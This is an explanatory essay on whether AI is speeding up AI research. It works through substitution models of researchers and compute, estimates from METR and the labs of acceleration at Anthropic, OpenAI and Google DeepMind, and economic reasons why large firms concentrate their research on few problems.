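With these illustrative exponents, quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.9, and quadrupling both multiplies it by 4. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but progress has no upper limit, so enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

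One way to estimate the exponents is from spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's exponent equals that input's share of the budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. That leaves about one-third for labour, so quadrupling labour alone gives only about 1.6-fold progress.

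The second form has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily a lab can switch between inputs. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab will use about 2% more compute per researcher. With equal weights, the formula is

progress ∝ (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/L + 1/C). If compute stays at 1 and research labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and progress approaches 2, which is double the original rate.

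| Labour, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | CES, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. Unlimited labour gives less than a twofold gain at ρ = −1.2, but about a 100-fold gain at ρ = −0.15, where σ is about 0.87. The estimates come from the wider economy, and AI research may behave differently.

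### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much compute per employee changed when chips became cheaper relative to wages.

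The first version of the model treats all research compute alike and gives σ = 2.58. Any value above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so more researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. The second version assumes progress depends on the number of experiments near frontier scale, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. If training runs become ten times larger, a lab needs ten times the research compute to run as many of these experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

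The two versions disagree because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. In both, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the period, so the first version suggests that labs were choosing the cheaper input. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because models were growing so fast, so the second version suggests that labs were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

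The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The estimate of σ would be the same for any constant fraction, but not if the fraction changed over time. It did change for Olmo, where development compute rose from about the same as the final runs used to 4.6 times as much.

The substitution result is also the less robust of the two. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, while in the second version it stayed near zero. Whitfill later co-wrote "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", which calls these findings inconclusive.

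Whether research focus or resources matter more may depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Labour can replace compute to the extent that researchers get better at this prediction. A direct test would give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

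### Diminishing returns

Even if a lab expands both inputs, it may get less from each increase. The best-known evidence is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep productivity growing at a steady rate.

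AI research seems to follow the same pattern. The efficiency of training methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Suppose that a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency starts at 1 and inputs keep growing at the same rate, efficiency would reach 243 after five years. If inputs stayed constant, it would reach only about 6.5. A lab with a constant budget would still make progress, but its percentage gain would shrink every year.

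Teams working at the same time may also try the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes" and represents it by raising research effort to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Phil Trammell, in a report summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that progress may also be limited by how well organisations can divide research work and combine the results.

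The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial exception. METR found that the average percentage gain per contribution had stayed steady since January 2025, and the work behind each contribution apparently had too. This somewhat surprised METR, since people should find the easiest improvements first. The estimate of effort relies on two interviews and a language model's guesses, and the contest covers little more than a year. Contestants also test their improvements on a tiny model, where checking an idea takes little compute.

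### Research taste

Researchers call the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results "research taste". A person who can predict that an experiment will fail doesn't need to run it. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggest other ways to learn more from limited compute, such as stopping experiments early, running smaller ones, and favouring improvements that don't need large tests.

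Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this skill in units of compute. They created eight research tasks, such as choosing training text for a small model, and recruited 24 experts. Each participant could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. To separate judgement from programming ability, they had participants only describe experiments, and the same AI system wrote and ran the code for everyone. In their measure, a participant who reaches another's score with half the compute has twice the experimental taste.

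Better judgement saved a lot of compute. The best expert attempts at the tests needed an estimated 7% of the budget to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved with all of it. The strongest AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

The strongest experts began by repeating the same run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. They also usually changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it seldom abandoned an idea midway because it tended to bundle several training runs together.

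Research taste is worth more when the compute budget is larger, which is one way that more resources make people more valuable instead of replacing them. In TasteVal, 40 chip-hours cost at most $100, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, so halving the chip-hours would have saved little. If the same skill carried over to a team with $100 million of experiment compute, doubling the team's taste could be worth as much as another $100 million of compute.

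However, these tasks were easier to judge than frontier research. Each had a clear score and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two AI systems fell by about half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The tasks also rewarded refinement more than invention. Of the experts' final entries, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components, 8% changed the structure of at least one component, and none introduced a new component.

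TasteVal assigns the problem in advance, so it measures how far judgement can stretch a compute budget within a research direction, but not the choice of direction.

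## What happens when AI does part of the research

The usual formulas for research have separate terms for labour and compute, because a lab hires people and buys chips. The two terms are harder to tell apart once AI systems do some of the work. In TasteVal, the participant that made the best use of its experiments was an AI system, which needed compute both to operate and to run the experiments.

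### Chips that supply labour

Under the formula in which progress grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a lab with a fixed number of researchers, all human, multiplies its progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, when it doubles its chips. If AI did all the research, doubling the chips would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so progress would double. Real labs are somewhere in between, and they move towards the second case as AI takes over more of the work. A poorer lab with excellent staff then loses part of its advantage, because a richer lab can buy much of what those staff do.

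AI can't yet do all of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the acceleration from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". AI labour of that kind tests ideas faster within a research direction that people have chosen, but the extra speed doesn't help if that direction is a dead end.

Better models also bring in revenue, which companies spend on more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

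### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

If AI systems find a better training method, the same chips can then do more AI research, which leads to further methods. Diminishing returns work against this loop.

Tom Davidson of Forethought describes the balance with a number called *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the common way to estimate it:

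r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

A simple case shows why the critical value is 1. Suppose a lab's stock of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the amount of AI labour. To keep efficiency doubling at regular intervals, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling.

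| r | Growth in effort needed per doubling | Growth in effort available | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 12 months each |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

If *r* is above 1, the loop speeds up until it reaches some other limit, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, but if *r* is below 1, progress continues at a slower and slower pace.

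The table leaves out experiments, which also need chips. With the exponents above, doubling AI labour while experiment compute stays fixed raises total research input only 1.46-fold. The loop would then speed up only if *r* were above about 1.8, unless better methods also reduced the compute experiments need. But labs keep buying chips. Kwa (2026) estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by the same formula raises research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labour doesn't change. Spending on chips can therefore sustain a loop that would otherwise fade.

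At an expert workshop in July 2025, it was still possible to doubt that AI had begun to do part of the research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes some observers who expected full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, and others who saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Since then, labs and outside evaluators have published measurements.

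### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. If output is the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code gives 2.83 times the output. The result hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than this formula assumes.

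The estimate changes more if AI writes longer code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines. At the middle estimate of 1.83, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in researchers' output shrinks to roughly twofold. Researchers may also be writing code that they would not have bothered to write by hand, which adds little to their output. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

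Labour is only one input to research, so if each researcher produced 2.5 times as much, research as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, each researcher would have to produce 3.5 times as much.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

Loss is closer to a result of research than the amount of code produced, which is an input. Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity, a measure of the models' uncertainty about the next token, had been falling by 2% a year and then fell at a rate of 14% a year. Other ways of fitting the trend make the new pace four to ten times the old one, according to Techkoll's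 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article on METR's analyses.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should lower loss by a little less each year. If loss falls faster instead, then compute began to grow much faster, methods improved, or both. OpenAI's chart can't show which, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

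Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and this concern is harder to dismiss than two others. The first, mentioned by Don't Worry About the Vase, is that the chart may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, too early to produce a break in 2026. The second is that newer models train on more code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. In the open models that Ivanov studied, however, it made little difference whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages.

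Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, the fall in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than the fall in OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can tell from the curves whose models predict text better.

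### Why loss and test scores disagree

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to plunge. Test scores should show one if OpenAI's models suddenly began improving several times faster.

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal while barely changing loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

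In a short research note on 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation along these lines. Models differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher because it predicts text better or because it reasons better over many tokens. The source of OpenAI's progress may have shifted from better reasoning to better text prediction.

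Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. Before 2026, 13 of those points come from longer reasoning and two from better prediction. Afterwards, five come from longer reasoning and ten from better prediction. Progress from better prediction is now five times as fast, but the index still rises by 15 points a year.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 well. If it is right, the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss is a poor measure of how much faster its finished models are improving. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why pretraining improved so suddenly.

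### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct study of AI's contribution took place inside Anthropic, where METR placed a small team for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. The team's combined workload was roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

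The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

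Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration is a factor other than AI, which the public version redacts.

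Anthropic was more cautious in its own public account, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures from the private version of the same document. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that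 it had met the policy's threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. If *r* is below 1, AI could speed up research once, as a new tool does, before diminishing returns wore the gain away. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is only slight evidence against a one-time gain, because a year of data from one lab may be too short a record for diminishing returns to show.

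### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab credited this to more compute and more investment in the organisation. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) covers these findings.

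In an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (as reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both statements could be true. The lab released several models in the weeks between them, and AI can be a major factor in progress while the overall pace stays steady, if other sources of progress are shrinking. But the October statement deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements and the November one didn't. The October statement also weakens any argument that infers the speed of research directly from the amount of AI-written code.

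### Four explanations for the acceleration

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but its test scores did not. At Anthropic, the clearest break is in test scores. The two breaks may have different causes.

AI labour is the only proposed explanation that would naturally cover both labs. Researchers everywhere got much better coding agents in late 2025 and 2026, and Kwa's estimate from code alone is large enough to account for most of the doubling at Anthropic. However, Google DeepMind also had such agents, which counts against this explanation.

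The second possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is growth in experiment compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That does not rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute, because their extra ideas are worth little until they are tested. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

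A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, the exponents give labour 55% of the combined gain, counted in doublings. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI labour alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times at 80%.

Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but it rests more on an incentive than on published data about Anthropic's experiment compute. The argument also requires that compute to have grown faster than before. If it was already tripling every year and kept tripling, it helped maintain the old pace but doesn't explain any of the increase. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, but that includes the cost of serving users.

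Even with perfect records, the split of credit between AI and chips would depend on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had produced more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither those ideas nor that reason to buy the chips, so AI gets nearly all the credit. If the question is instead what AI would have achieved with the old supply of chips, AI gets perhaps half.

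The third explanation applies to OpenAI. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once and then used computing power it could not use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for a large three-to-four-month training run.

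The timing and the individual models both fit this explanation. Loss started to improve with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only reached about the level of GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model, so some of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Since GPT-4, loss has fallen from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's first slope but only about a quarter of its second. Anthropic's steadier curve also supports this explanation, because a lab that had not fallen behind on pretraining had no backlog to release. This is the best of the four explanations for the fall in OpenAI's loss, though AI may well have helped with the repairs.

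The fourth explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2024), in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued that each lab had sped up only once. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research labour for that change, because the agents of the time were not good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in a similar way in late 2025.

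Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. On three measures, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models that rose about two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not targeted with reinforcement learning.

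The second half is less certain. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. It would also be a one-time gain, and it is hard to tell from so few models whether Anthropic's pace is still rising. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived and still found a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a leading factor.

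These explanations make different predictions, and each would need data that the labs mostly keep private.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research labour | The pace keeps rising as models improve, at every lab that relies on them | Progress per unit of experiment compute, before and after staff got each new model |
| More experiment compute | The pace follows chip purchases and slows when they slow | Yearly experiment compute, separate from final training runs and from serving users |
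| Repaired pretraining at OpenAI | Loss falls steeply until the backlog is used up, then more slowly | Loss plotted against training compute |
| Later reinforcement learning at Anthropic | Scores keep their new pace but don't speed up again | Reinforcement-learning compute for each model, and scores of models with equal loss |

AI labour probably did contribute to Anthropic's speed-up, since even Tadepalli's calculation attributes a large share to it. But the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the speed-up was 1.4 times or 1.7 times, or to rule out that a late start in reinforcement learning explains part of it.

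### Would scale-dependent methods slow the loop?

Past progress could be a misleading guide to the loop because of the scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Researchers estimate *r* from years when training runs grew enormously, and that growth inflated the measured gain. In a software intelligence explosion, methods improve much faster than anyone can build chips, so training compute would hardly grow and the true *r* would be lower than the estimate.

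Davidson accepts this argument but thinks its effect is small, because it depends on how AI companies measure their progress. The following numbers, which Davidson made up as an illustration, show the difference between two methods of measurement:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and new methods.
2. By the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods therefore seem to be 3.3 times as efficient.
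3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so at constant compute the gain is 2.5-fold.

Companies train new models every few months, and compute grows only a few-fold between generations, so increased scale can inflate the result only slightly.

How much the correction matters depends on how close *r* is to 1. In the example, the number of efficiency doublings per year falls by about a quarter. The same reduction would lower an estimated *r* of 1.5 to 1.14, and the loop would still speed up, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.91, and the loop would fade.

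The correction also covers only methods that the company has already found. If training compute stayed at one level, researchers might overlook methods that help only at a higher one, or find them and have no use for them. Davidson wants AI companies to publish both measurements. The second requires a lab to train one more model with its current methods on last year's budget, which costs less than the frontier model it has just finished.

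## Why large firms work on few research problems

AI labour can speed up work within a research direction, but people still choose the direction. At the largest companies, they choose under commercial pressures that university groups feel less. Economists have described four such pressures. More money relieves some but worsens others.

### Research for existing products

A large company earns more than a newcomer from a small improvement to something it already sells. If a product brings in $100 billion a year, a research team that raises sales by 1% adds $1 billion a year. To justify assigning those researchers to a new kind of product instead, the company would have to expect that product to bring in $1 billion a year, starting with no customers.

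Profit margins also affect which inventions companies work on. If two inventions are equally useful but the seller keeps 60% of the price of one and 10% of the other, companies will prefer the first. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* models how such differences, together with side effects that no customer pays for, can systematically distort which technologies companies develop. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI safety. Companies fund safety research, but it has to compete internally with projects that more obviously make money.

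Nolan (2026) gives a rare direct account of this pressure at Google DeepMind in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, based on interviews with three current employees and one former employee. One engineer said the company failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Coding agents then became the basis for more general products, such as tools that organise files and draft documents. Three engineers blamed the company's earlier priorities for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three release deadlines by August 2026. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding.

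The engineers were anonymous and had other complaints about the lab, so their explanation may be one-sided. Google's rivals were also responding to customer demand when they worked on coding. The case suggests that an old product can pull research towards the wrong problem, but not that commercial pressure always does.

### Replacing one's own business

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a company with no rivals has less reason to invent a replacement for its own product than a newcomer has. This became known as the replacement effect.

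Suppose a search engine earns $10 billion in profit. An AI assistant would earn $12 billion but make the search engine worthless, and developing it would cost $3 billion. A newcomer would gain $9 billion by developing the assistant. The search company would gain $12 billion, lose $10 billion and pay $3 billion, so it would end up $1 billion worse off.

The calculation changes once the search company expects a newcomer to build the assistant anyway, because the company will then lose its search profits whatever it does. If it can get half of the new market, it earns $6 billion by spending $3 billion and should go ahead. The replacement effect therefore delays a rich company until the threat from a newcomer becomes believable, and after that the company has a strong reason to spend.

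Google's behaviour after 2022 fits this pattern. Its researchers had introduced the Transformer in 2017, but as Nolan recounts, the company declared a "code red" only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because it feared for its search business. The effect is a weaker explanation for why Google did not build something like GPT-3 first, since GPT-3 was no obvious threat to search in 2020. The lack of conviction that Gwern described explains that better.

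### Safe improvement and uncertain search

In 1991, the organisational scholar James March distinguished between exploitation, or refining what an organisation already does well, and exploration, or searching for something new. Exploration produces results later and less reliably, so an organisation that learns from its recent results tends to explore less and less.

Suppose each of a company's ten research teams can take either a safe project worth 2 points or an exploratory one with a 10% chance of being worth 30. The exploratory project is worth 3 points on average, so the company should prefer it. But a team that explores has a 90% chance of producing nothing, and a manager whose promotion depends on that team will choose the safe project.

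A large firm can bear the risk of exploration better than a small one, provided it judges its teams together and waits long enough for results. If all ten of its teams explore, the chance that every one fails is only 35%, compared with 90% for a start-up with one team.

By the summer of 2026, DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. The lab began the project in 2018, and two of its leaders won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that most of the original authors had moved to other work, including projects built around the Gemini language model, and that nearly a quarter had left the company. John Jumper, one of the two prizewinners, had joined an internal group earlier that year to improve Google's AI coding.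 Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science research, said that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that it had since "evolved".

Randolph gives a less gloomy interpretation in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. AlphaFold had largely solved the problem DeepMind set for it, outside researchers had reproduced and extended much of the work, and many of the staff had moved more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, was not surprised by the decision, but said many related problems remain open, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work. Ending a finished project is not in itself a retreat from exploration. Where the staff went is better evidence of whether DeepMind retreated, but that evidence is mixed, since some moved to nuclear fusion, genomics and enzyme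 design.

### Races towards the same problem

Competition can narrow research even when every company judges its own prospects correctly. In a simple model, four labs each choose one of two problems. Solving problem A is worth 100 and solving problem B is worth 60. Each lab has a 50% chance of solving the problem it chooses, so two labs on the same problem have a 75% chance between them and three have 87.5%. The first lab to solve a problem gets its full value, and labs on the same problem are equally likely to be first.

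| Labs on A | Labs on B | Expected value of all research | Expected gain per lab on A | Expected gain per lab on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 93.75 | 23.4 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 117.5 | 29.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 37.5 | 22.5 |

Society does best with two labs on each problem. But that split won't last, because a lab on B expects 22.5 and could expect 29.2 by switching to A. After one lab switches, no lab gains by moving, so three labs stay on A and one on B. The third lab on A expects to win 29.2 but raises the expected value of research on A by only 12.5. The other 16.7 comes out of its two rivals' expected winnings.

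*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) applies the argument to research over time. Competing firms put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and solve them too soon, which leaves a poorer stock of open problems for later. When crowding is severe, it wastes so much that all the research is worth no more than if it had gone into the least valuable problem anyone works on.

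Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two distortions that can lead firms toward different kinds of projects. Firms rush into easy but less valuable projects before a rival can, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. Patents and prizes may not fix this, because they depend on what a firm discovered and not on what it could have discovered instead.

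*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) summarises a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers can improve the dominant technology or preserve a second-best one. They have strong reasons to choose the dominant one even when society would benefit from both. Whoever preserves the alternative rarely collects the full reward if it later proves useful. AT&T, for example, paid for some of the neural-network research during the field's lean years, but other companies earned most of the money from it. Once a technology is ahead, people also develop hardware, software and skills for it, as in Hooker's hardware lottery, which makes switching harder.

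In the four-lab model, rivalry causes the narrowing. A single company that owned all four labs would keep the full 120 and put two labs on each problem. So a large firm with little competition can work on a wider range of problems than several small ones, and several large firms in a close race are likely to crowd onto the same problem.

### Measuring the diversity of AI papers

Klinger and colleagues tested whether this has happened in AI. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, identified the AI papers by vocabulary typical of the field, and used two other databases to match authors to institutions. They then sorted the AI papers' summaries into 750 topics using a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together. They dropped the topics that were generic or hard to interpret, which left 557.

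The researchers measured topic diversity in three ways. Balance is higher when papers are spread more evenly over topics. Weitzman diversity adds up the differences between topics, regardless of how many papers each has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. If two topics each have half the papers and the distance between them is 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, the result falls to 0.072, but Weitzman diversity doesn't change.

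Measured by balance and Rao-Stirling diversity, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying in 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and then levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got similar results with another topic model, another way of finding AI papers, or an equal number of papers from each year. Some of these tests showed a decline in diversity, but most of the results showed that it stalled.

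In repeated samples of 1,000 papers each from companies and other institutions, the papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies published relatively more on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and running networks on GPUs. They published less on health, ethics, law and methods outside deep learning.

The gap between individual institutions was much smaller. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other organisations, adjusting for the year and the number of papers each published. Companies' research was less diverse than that of the other organisations in eight of nine regressions. The results table marks all nine differences as statistically significant at the 10% level or better, but only four have t-values, which compare each estimate with its uncertainty, large enough to support this.

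In the regressions, institutions that publish more are also more diverse, so the gap can be expressed as a difference in the number of papers. Assuming natural logarithms, being a company had the same effect on diversity as publishing at most 12% fewer papers in seven of the eight cases and 27% fewer in the eighth. A company could close even the largest gap by publishing about 37% more.

Companies may resemble one another, which would explain why together they cover clearly fewer topics than universities do, even though each company is nearly as broad as a university. The models of racing predict this pattern. Similarly, diversity within institutions generally rose a little from 2018 to 2020, while the diversity of the whole field did not change.

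Universities also differed from one another. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates have wide margins of error. These four also work with companies more than most universities do. Klinger and colleagues suspect that such collaboration spreads the companies' narrower interests, but they didn't test this, and top researchers may choose the same topics wherever they work.

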